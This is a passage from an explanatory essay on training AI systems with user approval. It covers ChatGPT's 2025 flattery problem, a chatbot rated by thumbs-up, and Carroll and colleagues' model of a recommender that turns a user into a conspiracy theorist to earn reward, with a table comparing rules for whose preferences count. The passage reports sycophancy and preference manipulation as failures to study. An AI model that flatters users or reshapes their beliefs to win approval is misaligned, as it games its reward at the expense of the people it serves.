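Evidence from real users so far points to milder problems. ChatGPT's April 2025 update showed that training on approval can go wrong outside a simulation, though the resulting flattery was easy to see. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a chatbot in public use whose developers trained models to predict thumbs-up ratings. The predictions agreed well with the developers' main measure of quality, but they proved unsuitable as a direct reward. As with Meta AI's hearts, the ratings often came during closing pleasantries, and users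 tended not to rate early clarifying questions. The developers now use the predictions only as an extra score when choosing among candidate answers. None of this shows a deployed chatbot learning to single out vulnerable people, but such behavior would be hard to detect in averages.

### When feedback changes the person

The user with the missing theatre tickets would withdraw the good rating after learning the truth. Some influence is harder to correct because it changes the standards the person uses to judge the agent. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, whose recommender can show him conspiracy theories. He would hate this at first, but once he has seen some, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more.

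They model this by letting the reward function itself change. At each step t, the person has a cognitive state θ_t, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the agent's action can affect the next one. If each action counts as the person judges it at the time, the agent maximises

Σ R_θt(s_t, a_t).

Showing Bob the first conspiracy theory scores −100, and each later one scores +100. If leaving him alone scores 0, two recommendations total 0 and three total +100. A recommender that plans at least three steps ahead therefore converts him, even though he would have objected at the start.

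Asking Bob a year later doesn't help, because he sincerely approves. Nor can the numbers settle whether he is right to. The same scores could describe someone who hates their first piano lesson and comes to love playing, and many people would call that influence good. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose judgement should count:

| Which preferences count | What happens to Bob | Cost of the rule |
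|---|---|---|
| Those he has at each moment | The agent converts him if it plans far enough ahead | Rewards changing people so that they are easier to please |
| Those he has at the end | The agent converts him | Ignores any earlier objection |
| Those he had at the start | The agent leaves him alone | Holds people to views they may have good reason to give up |
| Those he would have developed without the agent | The agent leaves him alone | Gives up on helping people improve their preferences further |
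| Those he has at each moment, but the agent mustn't alter how they develop | The agent leaves him alone | May allow the agent to do almost nothing |
| Those he has now, looking only one step ahead | The agent leaves him alone at first | Makes the agent less capable and can still favour clickbait |
| One set that the designer considers correct | Depends on the set | Somebody has to choose it |
| All those he could come to have, each of which must find the agent at least as good as no agent | The agent leaves him alone | Often permits only inaction |

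Rules that leave Bob alone can do badly in other cases. If he were already a conspiracy theorist when the developer recorded his preferences, an agent following the third rule would keep him one and pull him back if he began to have doubts. The same rule can also lead an agent to change people. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An agent that serves his original ambition would encourage him to become a poet and to remain one, however unhappy he was.

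The last rule, the authors' own proposal, allows influence only when every version of the person would accept the result. This rules out converting Bob, because his original self would object, and probably the piano lessons too. They present it as a cautious option and doubt that any one rule will suit every case. Their analysis also assumes that the designer knows all the preferences a person could come to have and how each action would change them, which no real developer does.

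Common training methods already resemble some of these rules. Carroll and colleagues compare recommenders that maximise engagement over time to the first rule, and the usual training of chat models on people's judgements of finished answers to the second. Liang and colleagues propose delaying the rating. This can correct a false belief about a purchase, but it gives more weight to the person's later preferences, so it could make Bob's case worse.

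A developer could at least measure the influence by running an A/B test in which only one group has the agent and asking both groups about their preferences before and after. However, a change confined to 2% of people could again be too small to notice. The developer could also ask people beforehand which changes they would welcome. Someone might agree to be talked into exercising but not into new political views. These answers would have the same drawback as the third rule, since people can't always foresee which changes they will have good reason to value.
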